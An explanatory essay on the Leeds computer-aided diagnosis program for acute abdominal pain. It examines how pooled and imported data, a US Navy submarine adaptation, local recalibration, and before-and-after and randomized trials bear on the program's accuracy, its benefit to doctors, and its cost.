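The two collections were of similar size, so size probably doesn't explain the difference in accuracy. Most of the difference was in false alarms, which occurred in 43% of the patients without bone cancer when the program used European data and 19% when it used Japanese data. The difference in sensitivity could be due to chance. Because the data came from scans rather than symptoms, doctors' vocabulary can't explain the result. But the result shows that importing a database can reduce a program's accuracy by about 20 percentage points, which is close to what the Leeds program lost between 1971 and 1986.

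### Pooling data from many countries

Pooling was the quickest way to get enough cases of the rare diseases. If the 6,000 patients in the international database had the same mix of diseases as the larger survey they came from, about 150 of them had a perforated ulcer. The Leeds unit would have needed nearly 20 years to see that many.

The disadvantage is that pooling averages the hospitals' frequencies. Suppose, as before, that Leeds doctors record rebound tenderness in 70% of appendicitis patients and 20% of those with non-specific pain, while stricter doctors in a second hospital record it in 45% and 10%. If both hospitals contribute equal numbers of patients, the pooled frequencies are 57.5% and 15%. The next table shows the probability of appendicitis for a patient who has the second finding but no rebound tenderness. The correct probability is 46% in Leeds and 58% in the second hospital.

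| Figures in the program | Program prints | Error in Leeds | Error in the second hospital |
|---|---|---|---|
| Leeds only | 46% | None | 12 points too low |
| Second hospital only | 58% | 12 points too high | None |
| Both, pooled | 53% | 7 points too high | 5 points too low |

Pooling the two hospitals' data reduces the largest error, but the program no longer gives the right answer for either hospital. This is a reasonable compromise for a hospital with no data of its own, but it would have made the program less accurate at Leeds, which had its own data.

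Pooling can also add to the double counting by creating a correlation between signs that are independent within each hospital. Suppose doctors in one hospital record each of two such signs in 80% of appendicitis patients, and doctors in the other record each in 40%. In the pooled data each sign has a frequency of 60%, so the program calculates that 36% of patients have both. The true figure is 40%, because a patient with one sign is more likely to have come from the hospital that records both more often.

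The pooled database did not restore the program's original accuracy in the 1986 trial. Adams and colleagues did not report how accurate the program would have been on the same patients using the Leeds figures, so it is unclear whether the pooled database was better or worse.

### Agreed definitions and the European project

Much of the trouble with pooling data arises because hospitals use the same word for different things. Hasman reports that doctors at different sites interpreted the program's terms differently, and warns that this could make the program dangerous to use. One response was to keep the program's method unchanged and get doctors to agree on what its terms meant.

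The European Community paid for the largest attempt, a project coordinated from Leeds. According to CORDIS, the Community's research information service, more than 450 clinicians and scientists from 64 institutions in 19 countries took part, and 18 medical societies contributed. The participants agreed on a minimum set of facts to collect from every patient with acute abdominal pain, a definition of each clinical feature, and criteria for diagnosing each disease. They put these into a structured form and translated it into most of the major European languages.

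They then collected 15,000 new cases on the form, because old records don't fit new definitions. If doctors change what they count as rebound tenderness, for example, the frequencies from before the change no longer apply.

The project had aimed for at least 10,000 patients, to include 100 cases of every disease that affects more than 0.9% of them. That target was slightly too low, since 0.9% of 10,000 is 90. With 15,000 patients, there would be about 135 cases of a disease that common. But the average institution contributed only about 234 patients. At the proportions in the worldwide survey, about 66 of these would have appendicitis and six a perforated ulcer. Few institutions could have built their own table from so few patients, although 66 cases are enough to show a large difference between a hospital's appendicitis patients and those at other hospitals.

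In *Computer-aided decision support in acute abdominal pain*, de Dombal (1990) thought that computer support helped mainly because it constantly prompted doctors towards "doing it right". Doing it right required an agreed view of what good medicine was, which he saw as a strong argument for studies across several countries. This is almost the opposite of the case for local databases, because de Dombal wanted hospitals to change their habits rather than have the program adapt to them.

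The two approaches are compatible in principle, but agreeing on a definition does not remove differences between patients in two countries. Doctors using the same form can also still disagree, as the four Danish clinicians did.

The project also planned to measure how much the new database improved the program's predictions. CORDIS reports fewer diagnostic errors and unnecessary operations at the participating institutions, but gives no figure for the program's accuracy. The improvements may have come from the forms and definitions, whether or not the predictions improved. Work on the language problem continued after the project. *Multilingual decision-support for the diagnosis of acute abdominal pain* (Ohmann, Eich and Keim, 1997) describes a further European project on the same complaint.

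### The program on American submarines

The US Navy tried nearly all of these remedies on one program. A nuclear submarine has no doctor, only a corpsman, a sailor with paramedical training. Abdominal pain was the most commonly reported illness on board, and the corpsman had no X-rays and often no contact with the shore. Helicopter evacuation could end the submarine's mission and risk the patient's life.

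With de Dombal's help, the Navy adapted the Leeds program to a desktop computer that submarines already carried. Ryack, Henderson and colleagues tested it in the emergency room of a naval hospital in San Diego (*An Evaluation of a Computer Based Medical Diagnostic/Information System for Nuclear Submarines*, 1979). Student corpsmen had about eight hours of training in recording the findings and using the computer. The patient numbers below are calculated from the percentages the researchers reported.

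| Final diagnosis | Patients | Program right | Doctors right |
|---|---|---|---|
| Non-specific abdominal pain | 71 | 44 | 53 |
| Appendicitis | 27 | 21 | 27 |
| Dyspepsia (indigestion) | 20 | 11 | 6 |
| Cholecystitis | 7 | 4 | 5 |
| Renal colic (pain from a kidney stone) | 4 | 1 | 4 |
| Small-bowel obstruction | 4 | 1 | 3 |
| All | 133 | 82 (61.6%) | 98 (73.7%) |

A program that always printed "non-specific abdominal pain" would have been right in 53% of the Navy's patients. Ryack and colleagues offered two main explanations for the poor result. The Leeds database covered patients of all ages, most of whom a doctor had already seen and referred, while the Navy's patients were between 14 and 60 and had come without seeing a doctor. The researchers also thought the corpsmen, who had little clinical experience, had probably not elicited or recorded the findings adequately. The study can't separate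 these explanations, because both applied to every patient.

Eight hours of training seems to have been too little. In the 1986 trial, most users who answered a survey said they had become familiar with the forms within two or three days and with the computer in about a week. But a doctor can know a form well and still press on an abdomen differently from a Leeds registrar. Hasman counts training clinicians as part of the considerable extra work that new sites required. A hospital would also have to repeat the training whenever new junior doctors arrived.

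The Navy then commissioned a new database from de Dombal in Leeds. *ABDX* (Southerland and Fisherkeller, 1987), the manual for the revised program, describes it as almost 1,000 cases in patients similar in age and medical condition to American submariners. The program now considered only men, and only five diseases besides non-specific pain. Corpsmen could press the question mark key for a definition if they were unsure what a question meant, and they could practice on easier and harder cases.

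These changes addressed the patients and the terms more than the corpsmen's inexperience. The manual was written for readers who could already take a history and examine a patient as the program required, but Ryack and colleagues had found it doubtful that the corpsmen could do this.

It was still unknown whether the new version was more accurate. The Naval Submarine Medical Research Laboratory's *Computer-Assisted Diagnosis Program for Acute Abdominal Pain* reported that the program had supported the initial diagnosis made on board at least 75% of the time. This figure measures how often the program agreed with the corpsman, and both could be wrong. The laboratory wanted a rigorous trial for safety but thought one unlikely because submarines were reporting too few cases. The database was suitable because it was matched to submarine crews, but these crews are young and the Navy screens them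 carefully, so there would never be many patients to test it on.

### Testing and recalibrating before use

A hospital with more patients could test a program before its doctors relied on it. Testing takes much less time than building a database. If the program recognizes about 80% of appendicitis cases, about 60 patients with the disease are enough to measure that figure to within 10 percentage points. The Leeds unit saw that many appendicitis patients in eight months.

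The hospital can use the same records to recalibrate the program, converting its printed probabilities into more accurate ones without counting individual findings again. If only half the patients given an 80% probability of a disease turn out to have it, the hospital can read 80% as 50%.

But recalibration uses only the printed figure, which limits what it can correct. In the emergency department described earlier, appendicitis is rarer than in Leeds and doctors record rebound tenderness more freely. Suppose, as in the earlier example, that the second finding occurs in 60% of patients with appendicitis and 15% of those with non-specific pain.

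| Patient | Program prints | Correct probability of appendicitis |
|---|---|---|
| Second finding only | 46% | 43% |
| Rebound tenderness only | 48% | 20% |

The program gives these two patients nearly the same probability, so recalibration would change both by nearly the same amount. Recalibration could correct the average for all patients given a probability near 50%, but the hospital would need new figures for rebound tenderness to distinguish between these two.

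Electronic records have made new figures easier to collect. A hospital can retrain a model, such as the second version of Epic's model, without gathering data on paper forms for years, but it still needs reliable final diagnoses.

Programs need local testing because one good result in an outside hospital does not show that they work everywhere. Outside tests still have some value, since a program that does well among very different patients is less likely to depend on one hospital's habits. But *A study of the transferability of influenza case detection systems* (2017) shows how misleading a single transfer can be. The researchers exchanged two systems between Intermountain Healthcare in Utah and the University of Pittsburgh Medical Center. Both systems took findings from emergency department notes and used Bayesian networks, which can allow for some of the links between findings that naive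 Bayes ignores.

The two systems performed about equally well at their home sites. The Pittsburgh system's performance changed little in Utah, but the Utah system lost accuracy in Pittsburgh. Both used the same method, so neither the method nor performance at home indicated which system would transfer well. Waiting for more clinical information improved both systems in both places.

The Leeds program's own record is stronger evidence for local testing, because the program was the same and only the hospitals differed. A surgeon in Akershus who had read only the Canadian test would have expected far fewer errors than the program made there. Tests in several hospitals are more useful than a test in one because they show how widely the results vary. But when results vary as much as these did, a new hospital can learn how accurate the program is there only by testing it on its own patients.

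## Whether doctors were still helped by a less accurate program

A program that falls short of its best results can still help a doctor if it is sometimes right when the doctor would be wrong. In the 1986 trial, the program was right in about 70% of patients. Before hospitals began using it, the first hospital doctor to see each patient was right in only 45.6%, so a junior doctor who copied the program's diagnosis would have made far fewer mistakes.

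### Doctors before and after the computer arrived

Adams and colleagues compared 4,075 patients seen before the computer arrived with 12,662 seen afterwards.

| Measure | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| First doctor's diagnosis right | 45.6% | 65.3% |
| Surgical team right after investigation | 57.9% | 74.2% |
| First doctor failed to suspect a condition needing emergency surgery | 6.3% | 2.7% |
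| Appendicitis patients whose appendix had perforated before surgery | 23.7% | 11.5% |
| Decisions that dangerously delayed surgery or otherwise put life at risk | 0.9% | 0.2% |
| Deaths | 1.20% | 0.92% |

Unnecessary operations also became less common. In hospitals that admitted patients straight to surgical wards, the share of patients with non-specific pain who were operated on fell from 25.2% to 10.4%. In hospitals where patients came through the emergency department, it fell from 9.5% to 5.6%. Perforations fell as well, so diagnosis had probably improved, and surgeons had not simply become more reluctant to operate.

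Deaths linked to a dangerous decision fell from 0.17% to 0.04%, but this could easily be due to chance, because those percentages represent only about seven people before and five after.

Some of the improvement in first diagnoses came from doctors simply writing one down. The researchers counted a blank as an error, and blanks fell from 14% of patients to 2%. Excluding the blanks, accuracy rose from 53% to 67%, a gain of 14 percentage points instead of 20. Some of the doctors who left a blank may have had the right diagnosis in mind but not recorded it.

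### Weaknesses of the comparison

A before-and-after comparison cannot separate the computer's effect from the effects of anything else that changed at the same time, including the doctors themselves and the attention they received. Liu and colleagues left the 1986 trial out of their review of effects on patients because it was not randomized. They also objected to the pooling of data from eight centres that had used different protocols.

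The mix of hospitals in the pooled figures changed between the two periods, with the two Leeds hospitals supplying 31% of the patients in the first and 44% in the second. This change can't explain the whole improvement, because Adams and colleagues also plotted each hospital separately and found similar trends.

The figures for hospital admissions are more doubtful. At the General Infirmary in Leeds, doctors admitted 78.6% of patients before the computer arrived and 54.6% afterwards. The hospital recorded 600 patients in the first period and 2,759 in the next two years. If patients arrived at a steady rate, as the researchers reported, the first period lasted about five months. If it lasted a year, the early records probably missed many people who went straight home, and including such people later would have made the admission rate seem to fall. Whipps Cross recorded patients at a steadier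 rate, and its admission rate fell much less, from 42.8% to 37.2%.

### Forms, computers and feedback

In the four hospitals where the researchers divided the doctors into groups, the results show roughly how much the form, the computer and feedback on the doctors' own accuracy each contributed.

| What doctors had | First diagnosis right |
|---|---|
| None of these | 45.7% |
| Form | 56.7% |
| Form and computer | 64.8% |
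| Form, computer and feedback | 68% or more in every hospital |

The form alone added 11 points, and the computer added another 8. In a statistical analysis, Adams and colleagues likewise found that forms and computers contributed about equally. They did not say how they assigned doctors to the groups, so the groups may have differed from the start.

Charles Friedman and Jeremy Wyatt, who study medical computing, reached a very different conclusion from the same trial. Of the 27-percentage-point improvement six months after the system arrived, they attributed 14 points to the form, 13 to feedback and only one to the computer's advice, according to a review Wyatt co-wrote with Liu and others.

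Both analyses could be right if feedback and the computer corrected many of the same errors. For example, a doctor may keep diagnosing appendicitis in patients with non-specific pain. A computer printout may prevent the error in one patient, and a monthly feedback report may stop the doctor from repeating it. The computer would then help a doctor who has only the form, but add little for one who already receives feedback. How much of the improvement is attributed to each would depend on which one the analyst adds first.

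### The trial at Whipps Cross

A randomized trial should answer such questions better, but Liu and colleagues found only one that met their standards. Wellwood and colleagues published it in 1992, with results for 40 doctors and 5,193 patients at Whipps Cross. The last two columns of the table give percentages of all patients in the group.

| Doctors' aids | Patients | Admitted | Appendicitis recognized | Perforated appendix | Operation found nothing |
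|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 1,610 | 42.8% | 29 of 102 (28%) | 1.3% | 1.9% |
| Form | 1,598 | 38.2% | 39 of 92 (42%) | 0.8% | 1.5% |
| Form and computer | 986 | 38.5% | 35 of 73 (48%) | 0.6% | 1.2% |
| Form, computer and monthly feedback meetings | 999 | 34.2% | 26 of 57 (46%) | 0.7% | 1.2% |

Liu and colleagues concluded that the aids reduced admissions and found no clear difference in perforations or unnecessary operations. They describe all four groups as randomized, but that seems wrong given the numbers.

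In the 1986 report, Whipps Cross had 1,611 patients before the computer arrived, and doctors admitted 689 of them. The unaided group in the 1992 paper has 1,610 patients and also 689 admissions. The three aided groups total 3,583 patients and 1,332 admissions, exactly the figures for Whipps Cross after the computer arrived. Such a match is very unlikely to be chance, so the unaided group almost certainly came from the earlier period, and only the three aided groups can have been randomized against one another. This makes the 2006 review's description puzzling, since Wellwood co-wrote it.

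If so, the fall in admissions from 42.8% is another before-and-after result. The randomized comparison is between the form alone and the form with a computer, and admission rates in those groups were almost identical, at 38.2% and 38.5%. Doctors in the two computer groups together recognized 47% of appendicitis cases, compared with 42% for those with only the form. The 95% confidence interval for that difference runs from about 9 points worse to 18 points better, and it would be wider if it allowed for differences between individual doctors. Admissions were lowest among doctors who attended the feedback meetings, but there were only eight such doctors, so a few individuals could have produced the gap.

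The trial was also a weak test of the computer because doctors often didn't use it. Doctors with access to it consulted it in half of the eligible cases, and had its answer before making their own diagnosis in only 39%. If seeing the printout raised their recognition of appendicitis by 10 percentage points, the figure for the whole group would have risen by only about four, which was too little for the trial to detect.

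The 2006 review gives two very different figures, from different patients, for how often unaided doctors in this trial recognized appendicitis. The lower figure, 28.4%, is 29 of the 102 cases in the unaided group. The higher, 79.2%, is 103 of 130 cases, which matches the total for the two computer groups. But the first doctors to see those patients recognized only 61 of the 130 cases, so the higher figure probably reflects diagnoses made by more senior doctors or later in the patients' stay.

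The program recognized 82 of the same 130 appendicitis cases at Whipps Cross, fewer than whoever made the 103 correct diagnoses. It missed more than a third of the cases, but the junior doctors it advised missed more than half, so it could still help them. It was less useful to experienced surgeons. In the later European project, some hospitals where senior doctors saw patients first improved little.

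### Did the form do most of the work?

Sutton credited much of the improvement to structured recording and some to feedback, and thought future work should concentrate on these instead of the computer. The original Leeds trial supports this view. The share of appendixes that perforated before surgery fell from 36% to 4% during the trial. The researchers withheld the computer's printouts from the clinical team for at least the first eleven months, so its advice did not cause the improvement in the doctors' decisions during that time.

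The form is also less likely to become less useful in another hospital. It reminds doctors to ask where the pain began and to check for rebound tenderness, which is sensible in any hospital. It doesn't use figures on how often appendicitis patients in Leeds had each finding, so it isn't affected when those frequencies differ elsewhere.

Some evidence suggests that the computer helped too. Besides the extra eight points in 1986, long-term reports describe periods when the computer was unavailable but doctors kept using the forms. During those periods, perforations and unnecessary operations moved back towards their earlier levels. But losing the computer may also have reduced feedback and interest in the project, which could explain the change.

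Advice from a diagnostic aid can also make doctors worse in some respects. Liu and colleagues describe a 1999 study by Ohmann and colleagues of a different aid, an appendicitis score. Doctors who received the score correctly ruled out appendicitis in 78.1% of patients who did not have it, compared with 86.4% for doctors who did not receive the score. They recognised appendicitis slightly more often, in 95.5% of patients who had it compared with 91.5%, but that difference could be due to chance. Like the favourable studies, this one was weakened by its uncontrolled before-and-after design.

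The form and feedback probably produced most of the benefit. Consulting the computer probably improved junior doctors' first diagnoses somewhat, but no randomized evidence shows that patients did better with the computer than with the form alone.

### Hospitals that kept the system and hospitals that gave it up

Airedale, a district hospital in Yorkshire, used the system for twelve years and 5,512 cases. Adams and colleagues list it among the places where doctors' accuracy had improved. Its experience shows that an ordinary hospital could keep such a system going, though perhaps only with unusually committed staff.

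Seven health districts in north-west England introduced the system on trial in 1987, but after twelve months only two still used it routinely. Clyma and Lancaster (1993), in *Computer aided diagnosis of abdominal pain: implementation difficulties in the North Western Region*, interviewed people involved in each district, including chief executives, consultants and clerical staff. Inaccurate diagnosis was not among the three main causes they identified, which were too little support from consultants, junior doctors' dislike of the system, and not enough clerical help.

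Enthusiasm also faded in one of the eight centres of the 1986 trial, where doctors used the computer for 64% of patients at first and eventually for only 10%, according to Liu and colleagues. Part of the problem was the time the system took. At Whipps Cross, the form took about three minutes and the computer another five, and doctors skipped the computer when they were overworked or thought the case was easy. In the survey after the 1986 trial, 30% of the users who replied said the system took too long when they were busy, though 94% wanted it to be more widely available.

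Emergency doctors elsewhere used a similar program more when it ran on a faster machine. In 1982, when it ran on a distant mainframe and took six minutes, they used it for 15% of patients. After it moved to a personal computer and took two minutes, a different group of doctors used it for 44%.

### What the computer was worth

Adams and colleagues estimated that the system had saved £748,000 over two years. Nearly all of this came from 8,516 fewer nights in hospital, worth about £724,000 at £85 each. The researchers recognized that an empty bed doesn't save a hospital the full average cost of a night, and they put the direct savings at £210,000. Equipment, upkeep and an assistant for all eight centres would have cost about £76,000 over the same period. But these savings depend on the before-and-after comparison and include the effects of the forms and feedback.

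Liu and colleagues estimated that a paper checklist is 100 to 900 times more cost-effective than a computer. They assumed that the two work equally well, then compared the 2004 price of one handheld computer, £70 to £450, with that of one sheet of paper, under 50p. This greatly exaggerates the difference, because a computer can be used for thousands of patients and a sheet for only one. Whipps Cross saw about 1,800 of these patients a year, so a year's forms at 50p each would have cost £900, twice the price of the most expensive handheld computer.

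Using paper forms alone is still cheaper, since a hospital with the computer needs the forms too. At 1986 prices, a computer and part-time assistant at Whipps Cross would have added about £2.65 per patient over two years. Saving one hospital night for every 32 patients would have covered this, by the trial's own valuation of a night. The randomized groups showed no sign that the computer saved nights by reducing admissions, because doctors with the form alone admitted no more patients than doctors who also had the computer.
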